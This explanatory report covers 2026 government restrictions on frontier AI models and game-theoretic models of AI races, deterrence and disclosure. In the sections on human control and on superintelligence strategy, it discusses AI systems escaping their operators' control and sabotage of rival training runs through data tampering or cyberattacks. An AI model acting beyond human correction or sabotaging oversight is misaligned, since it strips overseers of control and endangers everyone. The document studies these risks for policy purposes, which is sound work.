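# National security reasons for restricting advanced AI, and their effect on global security

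## What is restricted, by whom and for what stated reasons

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to end access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. The company switched off both models for all its customers worldwide to make sure it complied, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

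National security has become one of the main reasons governments and companies give for restricting access to advanced AI. The restrictions apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Supporters argue that restrictions keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Critics answer that they push rivals to race, send users to other suppliers and weaken the cooperation needed to deal with shared dangers. Both sides can be right about the same measure, so it matters whom the measure makes safer as well as whether it makes anyone safer.

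National security is the protection of one state, its people and its institutions. Global security is the safety of all states from shared dangers, including those no government intends, such as an accident whose effects cross borders. A measure can make one state safer while increasing the danger to everyone else and, in the longer run, to that state too.

### Where AI can be restricted

Building a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so hardware is the earliest point at which a government can intervene. The usual instrument is an export control, a legal rule requiring a licence to send an item or technology to certain foreign persons or countries. Companies can also rent chips remotely. To cover this, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, extended its licensing in November 2026 to chips bound for foreign data centres that supply large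 amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards. A developer may keep the weights secret or release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that people with enough computing power can then use the model as they like, including for cyber attacks. Publication is hard to undo. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. A government that wants to stop the spread of weights has to act before release.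 In the United States, this would raise a constitutional problem because courts have not settled whether weights are a form of speech, a question that *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) examines. An American rule of January 2025 would have put weights under export licensing, but the government never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026.

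Most users of a closed model have no access to its weights. They send requests over the internet to a model running on computers the developer controls, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The developer can refuse customers, filter their requests and shut down the service. It can also practise staged access, releasing a model first to selected users and only later, or never, to the public. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in steps. Louise Marie Hurel recounts that release in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. OpenAI chose to stage the GPT-2 release itself, but in June 2026 it limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions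 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Lawyers disagree on whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export. Tech Policy Press observed after the June order that export controls developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, and are a poor fit for a service that anyone can use at any time. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces the official position to advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June letter to Anthropic was based on the opposite view. It also relied on US law's treatment of the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", which allowed the order to cover foreign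 engineers working in an American office.

In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to the Ministry of Commerce's answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but selling foreigners access to the same model through an API would not. US officials, by contrast, claimed the power to restrict this kind of hosted access.

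The remaining point of control is knowledge, which includes training methods, research results and techniques for finding software flaws. US rules already cover non-public technical data. The Chinese proposal would ban companies from exporting techniques by which AI generates and mutates malicious code, and would require a licence to export techniques for AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. China's Ministry of Commerce would exempt anything already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption is sensible because licensing cannot make published information secret again, but it also gives a cautious government a motive to intervene before researchers publish.

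Except for chip controls, which can slow or prevent training, these measures govern who may use a model and do not restrict its development. The company that built a model, or a government, may still use it when the public cannot. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created the category of covered frontier model for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and it may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing of new models. Three days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the president signed a memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models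 "broadly available to national security professionals". The report also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Closing a model to the public does not prevent its theft from those who still hold it or correct faults in the model.

### The security reasons

Officials and companies use the one phrase, national security, for several different fears.

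Misuse by criminals or terrorists appears in both American and Chinese documents. In his June order, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. China's Ministry of Commerce warned that autonomous tools for writing malicious code could endanger national security and the common security of humankind if non-state actors had them. Anthropic had held Mythos back from wide release after warning of the model's hacking abilities. A ransomware gang with better tools can attack a hospital in any country, and few governments gain from that, apart from those that shelter such gangs.

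Another stated reason is to prevent use by hostile states. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a letter, seen by the news agency Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared Anthropic's models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its November chip rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The US government does not object to military and intelligence use as such, since the president ordered more of it at home. The concern is for the security of one state or alliance, and an official on the other side could write the same letter with the country names swapped. Weapons of mass destruction are a partial exception, because their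 use could also harm uninvolved states.

A third fear is theft and copying. The White House said the June order aimed in part to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Chinese analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies. A competitor with only ordinary access to a stronger model can copy it through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Theft and copying mainly harm the state and company that paid for the original, but they become a shared problem when the copy reaches people who remove the safeguards or pass the weights on.

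Keeping a national lead is the most openly one-sided of the reasons, since two rivals cannot both be ahead. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme of AI exports to "secure our continued technological dominance" (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). Restrictions can work against this aim. The order sought the adoption of American AI around the world, but a foreign customer who has seen Washington cut off a model overnight has reason to hesitate before depending on another.

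The last fear is loss of human control, in which an AI system acts in ways that its operators cannot correct or stop. China's Ministry of Commerce said that one purpose of its proposals was to keep AI under human control. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the problem, and the Congressional Research Service saw in the order a continuing shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards protection against outside threats. But the presidential memorandum of the same week called for AI systems adopted for national security to be "steerable, and controllable". Loss of control threatens everyone, including people in the country that built the system. Restriction can help by limiting how many people run a powerful model without safeguards, but denying foreigners access to a model does not make it easier for the remaining users to control.

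A single measure usually rests on several of these reasons. The June order cites cyber defence, intellectual property and "global AI dominance" within a few paragraphs, and a policy based on it could succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A stated reason also doesn't prove the motive. RUSI's Hurel notes that talk of dangerous models can raise investors' expectations, and that a company may benefit commercially from being one of the government's trusted partners. This applies to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments have comparable interests, since they can use a technology they are able to withhold as a bargaining tool.

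### Five effects on danger

Restriction can change the danger in five ways. Two of them lower it, and the other three tend to raise it.

*Denial* means that fewer dangerous actors get the capability. How much it achieves depends on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic disputed the June order on this ground, arguing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. If the company was right, that part of the order denied attackers very little.

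A *head start* gives defenders a capability before attackers have it, so they have time to find and repair weaknesses. Much of Executive Order 14409 depends on this. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and it directs officials to ease access to covered models, where appropriate, for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The head start can last no longer than the capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of ability and another matching it. Its benefits are also uneven, since a hospital that is not a trusted partner gains only if it receives and installs the patches.

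*Rival reaction* occurs when other states respond by racing to build the capability or by restricting their own. China's Ministry of Commerce said that all major economies already control exports in sensitive fields and that its own controls target no particular country. Reporters nonetheless linked the proposals to Beijing's competition with Washington, as in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The order of events is consistent with either a reaction or a decision China made for its own reasons.

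Users and developers who lose access, or fear losing it, may move to other suppliers (*displacement*). *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, describes start-ups and research institutions around the world that have turned to Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to Silicon Valley, and RUSI's Hurel expects American restrictions to push more countries the same way. Displacement is more dangerous if the new supplier has weaker safeguards or has published weights that it cannot withdraw. It might do little harm, or even some good, if the substitute is much less capable.

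*Lost cooperation* means less shared testing, less warning and less trust. Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute, the US government and private testers helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before it went on sale. A ban on all foreign nationals would, as worded, exclude the British testers. The damage is hard to see from outside because it consists largely of things that do not happen, such as flaws going unreported or governments not calling each other.

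A restriction can benefit some people and harm others. Denial and a head start usually come early and mostly benefit the restricting state and its partners. Rivals' reactions, displacement and lost cooperation build up more slowly and spread across many countries. A government can therefore choose a restriction that is sound by its own standards but leaves the world as a whole in more danger. A restriction can also protect countries that had no say in it, for example by keeping a tool for mass attack away from criminals.

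### What different kinds of evidence can prove

Formal theory, in which economists and political scientists model rivalry as a mathematical game, shows what follows from stated assumptions but cannot show that real governments or companies fit them. Official texts prove what a government said and which powers it claimed, but they do not establish its motives or the results. Historical cases such as nuclear secrecy or controls on encryption allow researchers to follow a restriction over decades, though those technologies differ from AI in how easily people can copy them. The decisions of 2026 concern AI itself, but they are few and recent, and nobody can observe what would have happened that summer without the June order.

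Measurements of capability lag set an upper limit on how long a head start can last, but they don't measure how defenders used the time. Controlled tests come closest to isolating a cause. Researchers give a model to some participants and not to others, and the difference in performance is the uplift. The result is established only for the people and task tested, and a laboratory exercise leaves out much of what a real attack requires. War games record how people behave in an imagined crisis, and surveys record how they say they would behave, but neither puts them under the pressures of office. Diplomatic records establish what states have argued and signed, but compliance needs separate proof. Secrecy hampers all of this work. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as covered, so outside researchers cannot check whether the models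 above the line are as dangerous as officials believe.

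## Theory: how one state's lead affects the danger to all

Most restrictions on AI protect one state's lead, which can reassure its government but alarm others. An alarmed government may then race, and could skip precautions to save time. Political scientists and economists have modelled both steps, and their models show which conditions must hold for a longer lead to make everyone safer.

### The security dilemma

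The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. He argued that because no authority stands above states to protect them, a government that cannot be sure of its neighbours builds up its own power. The neighbours cannot be sure what that power is for, so they build up theirs. All of them can end up less safe than before, even if each only wants to defend itself.

In his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma", Robert Jervis used two conditions to explain why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defending is easier, a state can protect itself without threatening others much, as a town does by building a wall. The second is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful government can show its intentions by what it builds, and others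 can recognise an aggressor.

The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. States then gain by striking first, and even a peaceful state has to arm in ways that look aggressive. If attack has the advantage but outsiders can tell the preparations apart, states at least get a warning. If defence has the advantage but the preparations look alike, the security dilemma remains, though states have less reason to panic.

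The balance between attack and defence in AI varies by field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a strong advantage in biological terrorism and in cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. The balance is harder to judge for ordinary software, because a model that finds flaws helps both the engineers who fix them and the intruders who exploit them. In almost every field, it seems difficult to tell defensive uses of AI from offensive ones, because model weights look the same whether a hospital or a cyber command uses them, and one data centre can serve both. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that what one side considers reasonable hedging "appears to others as aggression".

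Restrictions have the same ambiguity. A government that bans chip exports may regard the ban as purely defensive, since it involves building no weapons. To other governments, the ban could be meant to keep dangerous tools from criminals, or to hold a rival back while the first government's own armed forces move ahead. In 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models within weeks of telling its agencies to spread the most advanced models among national security staff. A Chinese planner could reasonably prepare for the possibility that the restrictions are meant to hold China back.

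### A race in which precautions cost speed

Jervis was concerned with war. A race to build AI adds the danger of an accident that harms the winner along with everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this danger that many later models start from.

Several teams, which may be companies or states, compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

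A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let *D* be the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The laggard can give way, in which case the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s* and the laggard expects *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which would leave it with an expected value of about *s* − *D*. Overtaking does not pay as long as

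*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it sets its safety level at this ceiling, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *D*/*e*, falling to zero once *D* reaches *e*. Armstrong and colleagues get the same result for any number of teams, where *D* is the gap between the best two.

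With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the laggard to race is 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. At that level, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.30 whether it gives way or overtakes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the laggard would race, because its expected payoff would be 0.40 from overtaking and 0.35 from giving way.

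Suppose the leader's government then restricts exports and the lead grows to 0.4. If nothing else changes, the risk halves to 20%. But if the restriction also raises enmity to 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.5, and the risk rises to 50%. The laggard is more willing to take risks because a rival's success is now worth only 0.2 to it.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
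|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

The risk depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so a restriction lowers the risk if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. In the example, the lead grows by a third and enmity by 60%, so the restriction raises the risk.

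The restricting state also ends up worse off. It wins the race in both cases, but its expected value falls from 0.6 to 0.5, while the laggard's falls from 0.30 to 0.10. So in this version of the model, the leader does not have to choose between its own security and reducing the shared risk. A leader that makes the world more dangerous has misjudged its own interests, probably by counting the months it gained and ignoring the hostility it caused.

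### What the example depends on

The example assumes that enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The model does not link restrictions to enmity, and only evidence about actual rivals could show whether a restriction raises it, and by how much. No one has measured *D* or *e* for the United States and China either. The units are abstract. A lead of 1 is big enough for a team taking every precaution to tie with a rival taking none.

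The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, that teams choose once and cannot react, and that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. If careful work also made AI systems more useful, teams would face less pressure to neglect safety. The most important limitation for judging restrictions is that the only danger in the model is a failure by the winner. Because it leaves out criminals and terrorists, it omits the main benefit that governments claim for denying access. A restriction that raises the accident risk in the model could still be worthwhile if it kept a weapon from a terrorist group.

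More competitors can also increase the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between zero and 0.9 and enmity is at its maximum, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average risk of 70% with two teams and 85% with five, because the gap between the best two is typically smaller when there are more teams. A restriction that leads excluded countries to start their own frontier projects would add to the danger in this way, even if it did not increase enmity.

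Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms favour speed more. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of that critical number and lowers it on the other. By the same logic, officials should be cautious about chip controls, because taking away computing power delays a rival without necessarily making its work safer.

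*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) poses a more serious challenge to the formula. It examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a larger gap lowers the risk. When hostility is high, however, a larger gap raises the risk, whereas in the formula 1 − *D*/*e* a longer lead can never do so on its own. A restriction that lengthened the lead and also made the rival more hostile could therefore increase the danger through both changes.

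### What rivals know about each other

Restrictions usually come with secrecy, so it matters whether rivals are safer when they know less about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* became known for its surprising finding that information increases the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, its formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

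A team that knows only its own strength takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team rarely wins unless its rival is also weak. When everything is public, two teams take risks whenever they are close in strength, which happens more often. Complete ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, an exception that is easy to miss in the paper's summary.

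*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, luck also affects the outcome, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the chance of victory. As decisiveness grows without limit, the equations reduce to the rule derived above, with safety equal to lead divided by enmity. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing one's own strength, but the comparison between private and public knowledge changes.

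When states' capabilities are public knowledge, rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and abandon caution. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are decisive. As an example, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile build-up after 1957, when Washington believed exaggerated estimates of a hidden Soviet arsenal. Risk generally rises as leads become more decisive, so believing that a lead is decisive can also be dangerous. Officials who describe AI as a winner-takes-all contest may encourage the corner-cutting they fear, if their rivals believe them.

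All these races end after a single move. In a longer competition, information also lets each side check whether the other is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a possible disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can keep their technology level with safety knowledge.

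Whether the firms race or hold back depends on the hazard. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a permanent race is no longer in the firms' interest. Between these values, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, this middle range is from 0.5 to 1.

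In the middle range, secrecy can undermine restraint. If a firm's real progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, after a delay *L*, a firm that secretly returns to full speed can gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out. If restrained firms move at half speed (*g* = 0.5) and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months' progress at full speed. Past a certain delay, the temptation to do this is too strong and restraint collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. They model profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

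Slow detection can be even worse if stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that very poor monitoring can then make it rational for both firms never to stop, which makes disaster certain. Yet faster monitoring does not always help. When the firms trust each other only moderately, quick detection means that each loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and this can rule out an outcome in which both would have stopped at once. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

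These results answer a different question from the 2013 finding and do not contradict it. Ignorance may calm rivals who will never have the chance to cooperate, but it makes cooperation harder to sustain. A government that hides its best models gives up some chance of lasting cooperation in order to calm its rivals, and it can only be confident of calming them if the race is close and small leads are decisive.

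Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes furthest in the other direction. In this model, each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is taken from a published scenario and is not an estimate. Under a common rule on research effort, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. In the model, labs would slow to that same pace voluntarily if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would advance everyone's frontier, so each would bear the full hazard it added.

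This is close to an argument against restriction in general, but it applies only in narrow conditions. Gan acknowledges that in practice, research is published late, some of it stays private, and what is published also reaches foreign rivals. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI. The model therefore leaves out the risk that publishing findings could help criminals cause harm, even if it removed the motive to race.

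A leader may also be able to share selectively. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a competition in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, whether it works depends on the size of the gap between the rivals. A restriction can be part of such a bargain only if the excluded state receives something in return.

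### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Two well-known strategies for superintelligence address the problem of a rival's reaction, but their conclusions differ. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, assume that no great power will let another reach superintelligence alone. A rival has reason to wreck the leading state's project before it succeeds, because everyone would be in danger if that state lost control of its system, and rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control.

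Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or degrading a training run, to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems. They place missile strikes on data centres near the top but think them unnecessary. They argue that because each side expects such attacks, neither dares to rush for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists it among several attempts to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI.

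Terrorists are a separate problem, which the strategy addresses by keeping AI from them. States would track advanced chips, guard model weights against theft and require safeguards that detect malicious use. Great powers can share this aim because none of them benefits when a terrorist group obtains a biological weapon. In the race model, these measures need not change the lead or the enmity between the major states, as long as they do not also hold one of those states back. The restrictions of 2026 mostly mixed the two purposes, keeping AI from terrorists and holding back a rival state. Hendrycks and colleagues favour export controls and national competitiveness, but they reject an American crash programme to monopolise superintelligence. They argue that satellites could easily spot the facility it would need, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

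The main objection is that threats of sabotage keep the peace only if states can see and disrupt each other's projects, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Security at an AI company would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let in foreign intelligence services. A government that tightens security around model weights for good reasons may leave its rival unable to see what it is doing, and the rival may then assume the worst. Barnett and Scher expect this arrangement to keep misuse low but rate the risk of war as high.

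Hendrycks and colleagues answer that large AI projects are too big to hide or protect. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it. To make the arrangement less dangerous, they propose that states spell out which actions provoke which responses, site data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone.

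The reply is stronger on locating data centres than on knowing what they are used for. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but cannot show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. Barnett and Scher accept that visibility is probably high as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Jervis's conditions expose another weakness. If sabotage is as easy as the strategy assumes, attack has the advantage over defence, and a nervous government has reason to move early. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. A state whose data centre had been wrecked would have to retaliate by other means, and the conflict might then spread well beyond AI.

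### Whether a national race defeats itself

The case for the United States reaching superintelligence first assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions are true, a state that races to build it endangers the security it wants to protect.

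A state seeking a decisive lead in AI would have to survive three dangers. Nuclear-armed rivals may attack the project before it is finished, since they too understand what defeat would mean. If the project is finished, the state may lose control of a system that can by definition overpower any army. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, and the faster they grow, the less time there is to develop methods of control. If the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system would hold enormous power over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

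Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing for superintelligence cannot protect a decisive lead through secrecy. If spies can get into the project, rivals will copy the work and keep pace. If they cannot, rivals may decide that force is the only way to stop it. Securing model weights therefore makes theft less likely but an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman do not extend this argument to every kind of national advantage. A state can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing for superintelligence, so theirs is not an argument against chip controls as such.

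Other writers support the claim about control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a simple model in which AI is safe only while developers know how to handle a higher level of AI than they have reached. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level and draws researchers away from that work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on safety and that secrecy would stifle public debate.

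Katzke and Futerman conclude that the great powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 8, the chance would have to exceed one in three. If it were worth more than 10, a state would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

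A government's decision to race therefore depends on whether it believes that winning alone is better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a cautious state would race. The state sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers just as bad. Racing is the better choice for the state, although it exposes all of humanity to a risk that most people had no part in accepting. In this case, unlike in the worked example, pursuing one state's security conflicts with reducing the shared risk.

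Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show when each situation arises in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and vary how bad states think that catastrophe would be. If states consider it terrible enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are nearly level. Between these extremes, states may face the trust dilemma, or a responsible leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. A longer lead can therefore move two states out of an unavoidable race without giving the laggard a reason to stop. Some of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, but the group concedes that the conditions for one currently look limited.

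Some doubt that trust could ever be sufficient. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Hendrycks and colleagues are similarly sceptical of voluntary pauses, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

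Katzke and Futerman reply that governments could verify an agreement, because a project to build superintelligence would need so much energy, equipment and expert staff that a rival could hardly miss it. They add that the project would be "highly distinguishable" from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked before under those conditions. In Jervis's terms, outsiders could tell the dangerous activity from the harmless one.

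The point about size is persuasive, but the claim that the project would stand apart from civilian AI is much less persuasive. Barnett and Scher note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. These companies sell their models to the public, and the research that improves a commercial product may also bring superintelligence closer. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chips, training runs and internal models of ordinary businesses, rather than just searching for secret sites. Governments are now trying to keep much of this from foreigners.

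## Theory: when withholding a capability protects defenders

The race models leave out criminals and terrorists, the people governments most often say they want to stop. Withholding a capability from them makes others safer only if it does not also hold back the people who defend against them, and both groups can often use the same knowledge. For example, announcing a software flaw informs both the engineers who can repair it and the intruders who can exploit it.

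### Who gains more from publication

When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, it called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before they tell the public. Two master's students at Brown University also drew on computer security in criticizing the delay. They rebuilt the model and published it to show that an attacker could easily have done the same.

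Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that lessons from computer security might not hold for AI. They argued that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from each other, and whether they could apply it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. A scientific paper mostly helps capable people who lacked the idea, while finished code or model weights also help people with much less skill or money.

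How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how quickly it would spread. Most of these factors favour publishing software flaws. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, engineers can usually write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Publication helps defenders much less with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge design can help a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours build better shelters.

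Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembled the lock problem, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive on the telephone with artificial speech. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Programs that detect AI-generated material help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not count the wider benefits of open science.

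Since then, AI has become good at finding software flaws, where the case for disclosure is strongest. But AI also changes how fast each side works. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that an attacker only has to turn a flaw into a working attack, whereas a defender has to build and test a patch. If AI speeds up the technical work equally for both, the attacker's overall process speeds up more.

AI-written fixes may also be less complete than the older comparison assumed. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models in five software environments that had never been public. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three. After a fix had stopped the first attack, a different attack got through in 92 of 524 checks (18%). The checks were not independent, so this rate is only a rough guide.

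### Marginal risk as a test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step test for whether open-weight models add to what attackers could do without them. An assessor first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they had not shown that open models increased the danger.

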